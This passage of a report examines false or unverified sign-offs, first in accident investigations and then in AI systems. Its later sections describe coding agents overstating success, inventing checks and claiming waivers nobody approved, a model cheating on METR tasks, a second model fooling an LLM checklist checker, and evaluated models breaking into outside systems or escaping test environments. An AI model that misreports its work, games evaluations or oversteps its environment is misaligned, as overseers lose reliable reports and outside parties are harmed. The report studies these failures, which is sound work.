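Comparing thousands of checklists with their papers by hand would take too long, so NeurIPS tried using a language model for part of the work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial at the 2024 conference. Authors could volunteer to submit a paper with its checklist before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions, the model read the answer, the justification and the paper, wrote comments, and marked the item as fine or in need of improvement. Reviewers didn't see the results.

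The assistant received 234 submissions. Every submission got "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. A warning that nearly everyone receives does little to separate careless forms from careful ones. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after, about 70% found the assistant useful, fewer than had expected to. Among 52 responses that described problems, authors complained of inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14.

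In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper again after receiving the assistant's advice. They changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. The assistant's verdict improved on 13% of the questions with a new justification, compared with 7% of those where neither the answer nor the justification changed. Longer justifications therefore did little to improve the verdicts, and Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused any improvement in the papers.

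The researchers also tested whether someone could fool the assistant, though no real author is known to have done so. A second language model rewrote the justifications for the 234 submissions, with three attempts at each and no changes to the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases, the second model invented a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper. In others, it gave a made-up web address for the code. The assistant, which couldn't follow links, gave these answers full marks.

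The assistant's designers built it to help authors, not police them, so this test covered a use they had advised against. The result is still a useful warning, because a checker that reads only the submitted text will reward a persuasive justification, and language models can write one for every item in seconds. A minimum word count would be even easier to satisfy.

### Running the code instead of reading the form

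*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because an author with fabricated results can answer "yes" to every item. The checklist may not verify intention either, since an author can answer "yes" throughout without reading the questions. The work may not have been done even when the answers are consistent and the section numbers plausible, and a careful researcher may submit a contradictory form after misreading a heading. Confidential surveys suggest that false sign-offs are common, but they don't identify which forms contain them.

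Neither kind of evidence shows whether the work was done, but re-running the authors' code can come closer. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process in which authors declare which program produces each result and under what conditions. An AI agent then runs the program where it can and compares the output with the paper. In one example, the authors declared that a script would reproduce a table to within 0.001. The script ran without trouble, but its numbers didn't match the paper's. A reviewer approved a request for an explanation or a correction, and the authors had to respond. The same authors could truthfully have answered "yes" on a form that asked only whether they had provided code.

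## Accident investigations in which a sign-off hid a missing check

Accident investigators re-examine signed checklists, which few organisations do once the work is finished. They interview the signers, compare the paperwork with door logs and photographs, and can often establish what each person did before signing. Official inquiries have done this after a satellite was dropped, a military aircraft caught fire in flight and an airliner lost part of its fuselage.

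### A satellite nobody had bolted down

On 6 September 2003, a crew at a Lockheed Martin plant in Sunnyvale, California, was using a turnover cart to tilt the NOAA N-Prime weather satellite from upright to horizontal. At 13 degrees the satellite slid off and fell about three feet to the floor. NASA, which managed the project, had spent about $223 million on it. The satellite stood on an adapter plate, and the 24 bolts that should have held the plate to the cart were missing.

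NASA's *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004) traces the missing bolts to another satellite programme in the same building. On 27 August, its staff began converting the cart for their own use and took out the bolts. They then noticed a red tag marking the cart as faulty and decided to repair their own cart instead. They left the plate loose, added no warning and did not tell the N-Prime team. Company rules didn't require them to, because each team was supposed to check shared equipment before using it.

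That check was the "Assure Turnover Cart Configuration" step in the N-Prime procedure. Three people had to sign for it, and a note defined what each signature meant. The lead technician's meant "All steps followed and performed", the test engineer's meant "All steps performed and any torque witnessing", and the quality inspector's meant "All steps successfully completed".

The test engineer in charge "assured" the cart by looking at paperwork from an earlier operation. That paperwork may well have been correct when it was written, since the cart had been in use for another NOAA satellite until 26 August, the day before the other programme started work on it. The engineer had taken part in eight earlier cart set-ups but had always relied on the same technician to do them. That technician was absent after a dispute with the engineer about working on the satellite without approved paperwork.

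The lead technician signed without checking the bolts. The crew had phoned the inspector that morning, and he entered the hall at 6:42, according to the door log. By then the crew had prepared the cart, and the lift probably began at 6:45. The inspector could have delayed the lift to inspect the cart, but he trusted the crew and stamped the step. A later reader would have seen three people vouching for the cart, but all three signatures rested on one man's reading of an old document, which in THERP's terms is close to complete dependence.

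The inspector had some excuse. The procedure required inspectors to witness every step that had a space for their stamp, but it also required them to verify that the paperwork contained "evidence of work performed and/or completed data entry", which they could do afterwards. An inspector who followed only the second instruction could stamp a step because his colleagues had signed it. The board still classed the inspector's stamp and the lead technician's signature as violations, and found that staff routinely signed in this way.

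Two other people should have been there. A government quality representative had to be present whenever the satellite moved. When the crew phoned him at home at about 6:30, he told them to go ahead, and he arrived almost an hour after the satellite fell. He had previously been the plant's own quality manager. The procedure also required a safety engineer, but nobody told the safety office about the lift. Somebody noted this in the margin of the procedure, and the lift went ahead anyway.

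The crew came close to noticing that bolts were missing. A supervisor remarked on some empty bolt holes, but the engineer seems to have thought he meant the holes between the satellite and the plate, where crews normally fitted only 44 of 88 bolts. Technicians also wiped the plate with alcohol, including the places where the heads of the missing bolts should have stuck up.

The board recommended that procedures define "assure", "verify" and other ambiguous words, and that the company ban sign-off "without personal cognizance", meaning without first-hand knowledge of the work. It also asked for a separate sign-off for each step of a repeated procedure, central records for shared equipment and video cameras in the work area. Defining "assure" would have removed the engineer's excuse for relying on paperwork. The ban would have to be enforced, though, and the plant's record was poor. The Defense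 Contract Management Agency, which oversaw the plant for the government, had already cited several stamping violations, but its audits and summary reports described a healthy facility.

### A safety case accepted with its hazards still open

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review of the loss, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

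Much of the review concerned the Nimrod's safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, and normally lists the hazards and the evidence that each is under control. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team produced the safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work was done in 2001–2005 and cost £400,000, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the consultancy Aerossurance.

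BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The unfinished share was between 40% and 70%, depending on how many hazards fell into both groups. The labels were reasonably clear and, like Codd's A-marks, meant that somebody still had work to do.

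The customer accepted the work as complete, which hid the part that was unfinished. The review found that BAE Systems had given its customer the impression that the task was finished and had not disclosed how much it had left open. It also found that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. Anyone relying on the safety case would have assumed that an outside expert had examined the hazard analysis, but QinetiQ's approval was no evidence of that.

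The review's summary attributes much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. That record is evidence of safety, but it is little help in judging the risk of a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot surface. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance lists this rupture among the missed opportunities to learn from lesser incidents.

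Finishing the open items might not have saved XV230, since the review also found that the safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. But accepting the work with so many items open removed an obvious reason to look again. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. A shorter document would make open hazards easier to notice, but the customer would still have to refuse it until somebody dealt with them.

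In his speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the loss "an accident waiting to happen" and said its deeper causes were organisational and managerial.

### A door plug opened without a record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug was a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filling an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), concluded that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months before the accident.

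At Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, staff recorded each stage of assembly in a computer system. If they found a defect, they opened a defect report and a rework order and linked both to the inspection that had revealed it. The system blocked the last sign-off on that inspection until staff had cleared everything linked to it.

Anyone who disturbed a finished part of the aircraft also had to create a removal record, which did four things:

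- it cancelled the earlier quality approval of that part;
- it listed the steps needed to restore the part;
- it named the sign-offs each step required, ending with one from quality assurance;
- it was linked, like a defect report, to the inspection that had led to the work.

A removal record for the plug would have required an inspection after the plug was closed, and should have blocked the last sign-off until someone had done that inspection. Without the record, the system still showed the plug's installation as approved.

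The table traces the change in September 2023, using Boeing's production records and the separate message log where staff asked for help with problems. Spirit AeroSystems had supplied the fuselage and was responsible for repairing the rivets.

| Date | On the aircraft | In writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | An inspection called "OK to Install Blankets" finds five faulty rivets beside the plug; staff fit the insulation blankets the same day | Staff open a defect report and a rework order, and sign off all but the last step of the inspection |
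| 6 September | The faulty rivets are still in place | A Spirit mechanic and inspector record them as replaced; a Boeing inspector records them as "just painted over" |
| 17 September | The plug is in the way of the repair | A message mentions "opening/removing the mid exit door"; another adds, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first" |
| 18 September | The plug is open by 10:53 | A 7:00 message reports that the "door is being opened by mechanic"; nobody creates a removal record |
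| 19 September | Somebody closes the plug without its bolts between 17:09 and 18:39; wall panels now cover the area | A photograph in a text message shows three places where bolts are missing |
| 20 September | The panels hide the plug | An inspector signs the last step of "OK to Install Blankets" |

#### Opened or removed

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's written instruction required a removal record for opening the plug. The instruction covered partly removing or loosening a finished installation, and nobody could open the plug without taking out its four bolts. It should therefore have made no difference whether staff treated the plug as "opened" or "removed". The NTSB's report only partly supports a common explanation given after the accident, that staff had treated the plug as opened and that only a removal required an inspection.

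Still, the name "removal record" can easily be read more narrowly, with "removal" meaning taking the plug off the aircraft. A manager who read it that way could have concluded that the condition in the message of 17 September, "if removal needed", didn't apply to a plug that a mechanic only opened. The investigators did not establish that anyone reasoned this way. They found no removal record in the computer system, and Boeing searched its other records and found no sign that one had ever existed. None of the staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, or why there was no record.

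The missing record has other possible explanations. Boeing's instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which staff needed a record. Opening a plug was also rare. The most experienced member of the door team, who usually did the work and created the record, was on leave on both days, and the other four door workers interviewed had never opened one. But all four had created removal records for other work, and even the least experienced understood that taking out hardware generally required a record. A lack of training may explain why somebody handled the plug badly, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing record.

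#### The last signature

The inspector who signed on 20 September told investigators that she had not looked at the aircraft. She had checked that every step related to the rivet repair had a sign-off. Her signature was accurate in that sense, because the rivets were the reported problem and their paperwork was complete. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the structure behind the panels had passed, because "OK to Install Blankets" was an inspection of the fuselage structure for faults such as open holes and bent brackets. Boeing's own review after the accident found that she had signed without repeating the inspections, contrary to training.

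The inspection was also supposed to come before staff fitted the blankets, but they fitted them on 1 September, 19 days before she signed. Staff who partly signed off the inspection on the first day did not state clearly what work remained. The NTSB thought a proper entry might have given somebody a chance to notice the missing bolts, though it would not have replaced the removal record.

On 6 September, two Spirit signatures recorded the rivets as new, but a Boeing inspector examined them and rejected the repair. There was no record to prompt a similar inspection of the plug.

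The missing record also made the investigation harder. Boeing had kept the factory's security video for only 30 days, so the investigators worked out the plug's movements from text messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that the crew that moves finished aircraft had closed the plug. At the NTSB's hearing she accepted that the interviews had not identified who had closed it.

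#### What the NTSB blamed and recommended

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the removal process correctly. It also found that weak oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed. It recommended that Boeing write clear and concise guidance on when staff need a removal record, train them repeatedly in its use, and improve how it finds the causes of recurring problems.

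Boeing had tried similar measures before. It substantially revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and reminded staff of it in 12 alerts between 2020 and 2023. One executive told investigators that clarifications had made the instruction more complicated over time. After the accident, Boeing also changed its software so that only people with extra training could create a removal record. That should improve the records, but it could also tempt a hurried mechanic who lacks the training to do the work without one.

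The NTSB also recommended certifying a new plug design with devices that must be engaged before workers can fit the wall panel, and cords that leave any removed bolts hanging in view. These features would have helped even on an aircraft with no removal record.

### Recording a test that nobody did

In April 2024 Boeing told the FAA that it might not have carried out required inspections on some 787 airliners. The inspections confirm that electrical current can pass safely between the wings and the fuselage, for example after a lightning strike. The head of the 787 programme told staff that several people had recorded a test as complete without performing it, and that a colleague had reported something irregular. Boeing said there was no immediate danger to aircraft in service. The FAA opened an investigation into whether Boeing had completed the inspections and whether employees had falsified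 records.

If Boeing's account is right, the people signing knew what the test was but made false entries, so clearer wording or guidance would not have helped. Software that blocked the next sign-off until every entry was complete would also have let the aircraft through, because the required entry was there. The false entries came to light because a colleague saw how the work was being done and spoke up. Boeing could still run the test on the aircraft afterwards.

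Falsification is harder to recognise from the records alone. The entry marking the 737's rivets as replaced by Spirit was as untrue as a record of a test nobody ran. Spirit said its mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day. This could be an honest mistake, but it less easily explains why a Spirit inspector also signed for the repair. The Boeing inspector who looked at the rivets could tell that the entry was wrong, but not which of the three causes of a misleading record had produced it.

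### The sign-offs that investigators never see

An accident investigation works backwards from a loss, so it can show that a missing check mattered in one case, but not how often people skip the same check without consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews tilt 1,000 satellites on carts, 2% of the carts have missing bolts, a proper check finds the problem nine times in ten, and a satellite falls whenever the problem goes unnoticed. If crews skip the check on 200 jobs, on average four of those jobs end in a fall and 196 do not. The other 800 jobs produce 1.6 falls on average.

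Suppose crews skip a check on 20% of jobs, and 2% of those jobs end in a fall, compared with 0.2% of the others. Investigators would then find a skipped check behind 71% of the falls. But 98% of the jobs with a skipped check would end well, and nobody would investigate them. Someone who read only the accident reports could easily conclude that skipping a check usually leads to disaster, while the crews, who see mainly the uneventful jobs, could conclude that the check is pointless.

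The N-Prime board had evidence that signing without looking was routine at the plant. If so, the habit alone can't explain why this satellite fell and earlier ones didn't. This time another team had taken out the bolts, and the official check could not reveal it because people signed without looking. The engineer and the inspector can reasonably be blamed for not noticing, because either would probably have seen the empty holes if he had looked. The absent government representative is harder to blame, because he had watched more than 20 turnovers without ever seeing a crew bolt the plate to the cart, and NASA's board accepted that his presence might not have prevented the fall.

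Hindsight bias also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The remark about empty bolt holes sounds alarming now, but 44 other holes were empty on purpose. Crew members also noticed that the lift was going more smoothly than ever before. The board counted this as a missed opportunity, but most people would take it as good news.

Records from uneventful jobs can correct some of this bias, if somebody collects them. After the accident, Boeing searched its system and found 62 occasions since 2018, involving 28 aircraft, on which staff had recorded opening or removing a door plug. The paperwork was in order each time. However, the search could find only recorded openings, so it would have missed any unrecorded one, like the opening on the Alaska aircraft.

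The inspection of other aircraft is better evidence. The FAA grounded the 737-9s with door plugs until operators had checked them, and all 169 of the other aircraft inspected had their bolts in place. Missing bolts were therefore rare, but unrecorded openings may have been more common, because a mechanic could open a plug, refit every bolt and leave nothing for an inspector to find. Investigators of the Bedford business-jet crash avoided this problem because the flight recorder had also recorded earlier, uneventful takeoffs. Factories rarely have a comparable record of routine work.

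Complaints and audits reveal only some of the cases in between. From 2018 to 2023, the NTSB counted 16 regulatory compliance issues involving Boeing's removal instruction. They included missing paperwork for a panel and a wing panel that came off in flight. Boeing employees also filed 35 internal reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. In the year to September 2023, FAA audits at Renton produced 68 alleged failures to comply with the rules, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. These figures depend on who chose to report and which jobs an auditor examined, so they can't be used to calculate a rate either.

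## Work that AI coding agents report as finished

Factories keep few records of routine work, but AI coding agents can leave detailed ones. These AI systems take a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the login error", edit files, run commands and tests, and write a message when they stop. If someone keeps the log of an agent's commands and their output, researchers can compare what the agent reported with what it did.

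The closing message is a work report, the agent's account of what it did and what it established. It often mixes state claims ("the error is fixed") with act claims ("I ran all the tests"). In software change control, it increasingly serves as a signature, though it wasn't designed as one. A developer who hands over a whole task rarely follows each step, and may read little more than the report before accepting the change. Some developers barely review the code, a practice known as vibe coding. When a long task runs over several sessions, the agent in each new session depends on the notes left by the last one.

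### Claims that users caught

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real sessions between developers and agents from SWE-chat, a dataset drawn from public code repositories whose developers had opted into logging. They began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They classified 339 of these and left out the other 56 because the logs didn't show clearly what had gone wrong.

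| Category | Claims, of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent gave one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
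| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was already in a proposed change, which colleagues had accepted an hour before the fix existed |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims fit two categories.

In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this ensured they would exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it discarded any block of instructions that began with a comment, which every block did. A reviewer could have seen the lines the agent added, but nobody had checked that the tables existed before the agent reported that they would.

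The shares in the table cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. A user finds out quickly that a repair hasn't worked but may never notice a wrong explanation, so overstated success could make up less than 69.3% of all false claims.

Handling one of these claims took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and typing, and they can't include claims that nobody challenged.

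### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took at most one report from each. They excluded reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author compared each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

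A claim counted as unfaithful only if the log contained evidence against it or the claim went identifiably beyond what the log established. A missing test alone was not enough. If the evidence was unavailable, the claim stayed unresolved, but its report still counted among the 435. The 37% is therefore probably too low for this sample. It may not hold elsewhere, because the developers were early adopters working on public code.

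This rule also limits comparisons with people. An agent that skips testing may not be counted if its work is correct, whereas an auditor who took the same shortcut would have made a false sign-off. Most of the auditor surveys also counted people, not documents. The study of emergency doctors' notes is more comparable because it counted individual statements, but its observers treated any examination they did not see as unconfirmed, so the doctors faced a stricter standard than the agents.

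The false claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. Of the 435 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. For 409 of the reports, the total can be calculated from the published test results for the researchers' detector. Of the 2,356 claims in those reports that the researchers could settle, 484 were unfaithful, or about one in five. If those 484 claims had been scattered at random over reports of equal length, about 73% of reports would have contained at least one. The 57 reports with three or more must contain at least 336 of them. Longer reports probably explain part of this, since they contain more claims. Still, a developer who catches one false claim has good reason to check the rest of that report.

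#### What the detector's score measures

The detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and judge each one against the log of the work that preceded the report. Its macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. An F1 score combines the share of real problems a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

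FaithDetector found 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple request found 289 and raised 78. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with 21% of all claims.

Yang and colleagues scored the detector against their own labels. They had also designed it around the categories they had found, so the score measures how well it agrees with them. They acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. In one disagreement, an agent had reported that an installation command created a certain file. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but the detector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Their rule accepts some claims based on what normally happens, which is reasonable for a routine file but would be risky for a network connection.

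### Scope errors and invented checks

An AI coding agent's report that "all tests pass" can mislead in two ways. The tests may have passed but not cover the claim they are meant to support. Or the agent may have misreported the results or never run the tests.

In the SWE-chat sessions, scope errors were far more common. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung. Another agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check that passed had examined the previous version.

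Yang and colleagues put 56 claims (16.5%) in a subtype where the agent treated an edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle. It misreported an action in 13 claims and the outcome of a check in 21. Invented checks are most likely to be found among those 34 claims, 10% of the total, but many of them weren't inventions. In one, the agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, but filtered the output down to a line showing the number of files checked and the absence of automatic fixes. It then reported "All clean," although that line also appears when the tool has found errors.

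However, users may miss invented checks more often than scope errors. Someone who tries the program will notice that it hangs, but would have to read the log to notice that a test never ran. The share of invented checks could be higher than the share in these sessions.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks in which an agent got full marks without meeting the requirements. In the first, which wasn't a coding task, a web page returned only its opening fragment, with none of the list the agent needed. The agent still gave an item's number on the list and reported that it had verified everything. In the second, an agent wrote seven tests that all passed, but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. Luo and colleagues found too little evidence to treat either case as deliberate exploitation of the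 grading.

A command log exposes an invented check because the command is missing or its output differs from what the agent reported. It is less useful for catching a scope error, because the log shows a real pass and the reader still has to work out what the test covered.

### What an agent's own passing tests are worth

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether an agent's work is more likely to be correct when the agent's own run passes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Ten models worked through the chains with the same agent software, receiving each request in a fresh conversation and building on their own earlier work. After each submission, a separate program ran hidden tests based on the project developers' own tests. The agent never learned the result.

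The paper defines a silent miss as a submission that fails the hidden tests for its own request. A regression is a submission that breaks something that worked before. The self-testing figures appear to count both as misses, because their overall failure rate of 8.6% matches the share of graded requests that had either fault (4,787 of 55,545).

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the failed submissions followed a local run in which the agent's own tests had passed. The published rates imply that about 61% of all submissions followed such a run. These submissions failed 8.3% of the time, and the rest failed about 9% of the time, so learning that the agent's tests had passed would give a manager almost no more reason to trust the work.

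Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote rather than what the user requested. An agent that misreads the request will probably repeat the misreading in both its code and its tests. The result doesn't show that testing is useless. Agents presumably find and fix many mistakes while testing, and nearly all of them tested, so the untested group was too small for a good comparison.

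Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. A second AI model re-ran doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person relabelled these cases, so the 17% is approximate.

The paper also examines 300 misses and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs of five models. In 61% of the misses and 50% of the accepted submissions, the last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success. These figures can't be combined with the 59%, because the earlier runs used a different procedure and this count required an explicit claim of success. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, a test that later failed in the hidden check had already appeared in the agent's own output, and it was failing the last time it appeared there.

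### A waiver that nobody gave

An agent can also leave work undone by reporting that it wasn't required. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the programs' documentation. One stage turned the documentation into a checklist of features, a later stage wrote the code, and a separate agent audited the result. An agent could skip a checklist item only if it did not apply to the target system, for example because the manual described behaviour on another platform.

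Agents often skipped a feature and claimed it had been waived, although the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had approved none. Shafique and colleagues don't report how many times this happened.

If a coding agent falsely reports that a manager approved leaving out a feature, it has given a false "not applicable". A reader who believes the manager has already accepted the risk has little reason to look at the feature again. But a false waiver is easier to expose than many false ticks, because a real waiver should appear in the plan with the name of the person who approved it, and a reviewer can look for it without understanding the code.

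Agents also declared features complete when they had written only part of them or a placeholder. The new version of *less*, a program for reading text files, accepted and stored eleven options that had no effect. It passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, and the options still had no effect after four rounds of audit. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option worked, so treating a pass as evidence that it worked was another scope error.

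The most striking case was *make*, a program that builds other software from source code. The new version passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and took about another week to fix them.

When the researchers fed the finished programs random input and looked for crashes and hangs, the programs were still typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so. The comparison is fair because the researchers ran the same tests on both. The result doesn't contradict the false progress reports, since an option that does nothing will seldom crash.

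### When the next agent relies on the report

An unnoticed mistake does more damage when another request builds on it. In one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let five models continue after such a mistake as though nothing were wrong. The next request failed its own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after verified work. Some of the difference arises because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. When three of the models tried the same requests on the human developers' code instead of the faulty code, their failure rates were 9, 15 and 19 percentage points lower, although the 9-point difference could be chance.

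Whether an agent or a human wrote the code mattered much less. Once hidden tests had confirmed the earlier work, models did about one percentage point worse on average when they built on an agent's code than on a human's.

A second agent's approval is a weak safeguard when it judges only the finished code. Ten models reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations without knowing who had written them. They gave the right verdict 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. FaithDetector did much better, but its task was different. It compared the report with the log to judge whether the claims had support.

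*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models in a scripted benchmark passed 97% of tasks they started themselves, but 81% when they took over from a weaker model that had left faulty work or a false record.

Telling an agent that its work had failed helped, even without an explanation. Cuadron and Gupta sent one message after each failed request and allowed one repair attempt, which raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did after verified work. In a test with two models, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message without that detail.

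## Developers' statements that AI evaluations were run and safeguards were in place

AI developers also report on their own work. When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it added. The logs behind the card stay inside the company, so customers and regulators can't check the card against them, as a user can with a coding agent's report. They have to treat the card as an attestation, whether or not anyone signs it.

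### What "evaluation completed" leaves open

Suppose a release checklist has the item "Dangerous-capability evaluations completed", and the developer answers "yes". A reader would still need to know:

- which version of the model the testers used;
- how much computing power, time and skill they put into getting good results out of it;
- whether the safeguards were on or off;
- which results they left out or re-scored;
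- who checked the work, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

The tester's effort matters more in AI evaluations than on most checklists, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safe. A tester who barely tries to get a model to break into a computer will report that it can't.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, publishes enough detail to show how much evaluation results can vary. It gives a model software tasks of known length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the successes and failures to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used its own agent software, the program that lets a model run commands, and allowed up to 32 million tokens (units of text) per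 attempt. With OpenAI's Codex software the estimate was under an hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same. A developer who published only the lower figure could truthfully report a completed evaluation while showing a time horizon about a third as long.

Testers have good reason to run a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it can do, or on, to learn what the public can get out of it. Some tests remove only some of the safeguards. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring it puts on released models but kept the model's safety training, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

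Choosing which results to count can change the outcome even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated.

| Runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
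|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, moving the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

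METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A statement that METR evaluated the model and found it below the threshold would therefore be true, but a reader could wrongly infer that the finding was based on METR's own measurements.

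### A test environment that was supposed to be offline

The invented change-control form at the start of this report included the item "the test environment has no internet access." In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had been relying on the same claim, and that the claim was false.

Irregular, an outside company, builds and helps run some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In the prompt for each exercise, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Some of Irregular's environments did have internet access, and Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations while looking for the flag. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote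 that neither had known the environments were connected.

The false claim came to light because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

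Anthropic already had the evidence because it had kept transcripts of the runs. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine would have taken seconds and could have exposed the open connection before the first run.

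Anthropic's account doesn't specify exactly what was misunderstood. Two organisations can easily agree on "no internet access" without agreeing who will close the connection, and each can sincerely repeat the phrase because the other has. In that case, a second firm's confirmation adds nothing, as with complete dependence in THERP.

#### The review missed an incident too

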